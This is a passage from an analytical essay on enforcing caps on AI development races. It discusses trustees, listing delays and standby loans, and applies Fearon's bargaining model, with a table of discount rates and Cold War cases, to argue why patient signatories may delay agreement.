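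Trustees may also be unable to use their power when it matters, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Patient trustees might even favour a breach if they thought the company would use a lasting lead more responsibly than its rivals. They would then assign a high final value to winning, and their patience would give that value more weight. A trust is therefore more useful for keeping a cap if its rules require trustees to protect the agreement, and not only the public interest as they see it.

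Delaying a stock-market listing is a weaker measure. It can spare executives pressure over quarterly results, which may bring ρ closer to the owners' rate, but it also cuts off a source of cash. The cap in the four-signatory example fails if the cash-poor company's financing hazard rises from 0.06 to above about 0.11, so a delay that doubled the hazard would do more harm than good. OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is no evidence either way on whether delay helps, because the company had no cap to keep.

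If the main concern is a company running out of money, the signatories can offer a standby loan that is available only while the company complies. Removing the financing hazard would raise the cash-poor company's limit from 7.4 months to 9.4, the same as the cash-rich company's. The lenders would lose money if the company failed anyway, and the promise of a rescue might encourage it to take on too much debt. Restricting new commitments during the cap would reduce that risk.

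### Why patient signatories may take longer to agree

The terms above make a cap easier to keep, but some of them may make it harder to negotiate. Fearon argues that states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. A longer horizon makes enforcement easier, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms would last longer.

Suppose two versions of a cap are available, one favoring each signatory. The favored signatory would receive 3.5 a year and the other 2.5, and both receive 1 a year while they race and negotiate. A signatory could raise its payoff from 1 to 2.5 by conceding now, so it forgoes 1.5 for every year it holds out. If the other side concedes first, the signatory that held out gains an extra 1 a year from then on, which is worth 1/ρ at a discount rate of ρ. In Fearon's model, each side holds out without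 knowing when the other will give in. A signatory breaks even by holding out if the other side concedes at a rate of 1.5ρ a year. If both sides concede at that rate, the average wait is 1/(3ρ) years, unless one of them gives in at the start.

The signatory that accepts the worse version has a C of 2.5, so its threshold is (5−2.5)/(5−1) = 0.625. The table compares the average delay with the longest detection lag it could tolerate afterwards:

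| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Average wait for an agreement | Longest tolerable lag after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 months | 56 months |
| 0.39 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 0.68 | 6 months | 8 months |

Patience that lets the cap survive a lag of more than four years could therefore also delay agreement on the cap by more than three years. This result depends on the sides having few versions to choose from. If they can easily agree on a version in between, they may settle at once, although Fearon notes that long delays remain possible when neither side knows how badly the other wants a deal.

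The early Cold War fits this account. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He was willing to bear the cost of racing in the hope of a better deal. Fearon also points to trade talks in the 1960s, when negotiators made their main concessions only when the US government's authority to sign was about to expire. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, because complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations. Fearon found leaders' discount rates too hard to measure for a proper test.

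Bargaining over AI may be even harder because the balance of power is changing. Tingley finds that when one side expects to lose bargaining strength, a longer time horizon can make conflict more likely, because the other side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later advantage. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, applies a similar concern to Plan A. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but these concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would be easier for Washington to accept but less attractive to Beijing.

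Fearon's argument implies that negotiators should start with inspections, because states have no reason to bargain seriously over a cap they think nobody could enforce. Work on inspections can also begin before anyone agrees on the limits. Once inspections are possible, the signatories should settle how to divide the benefits before they discuss deposits, laws or other terms meant to make the cap last. Securing those terms first would raise the stakes of the division and give each side more reason to hold out for a larger share.

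A short first term would also help, since a temporary disadvantage is easier to accept than a permanent one. The signatories could choose a simple rule, such as the same ceiling for everyone, and leave harder questions for the renewal. However, the first term must be longer than the final period in which a signatory gains by breaching. With a six-month detection lag, that period lasts more than 12 months, so a one-year cap would be too short. If the lag were two months, a one-year cap would leave almost eight months before the final period began, which the signatories could use to negotiate a longer agreement.
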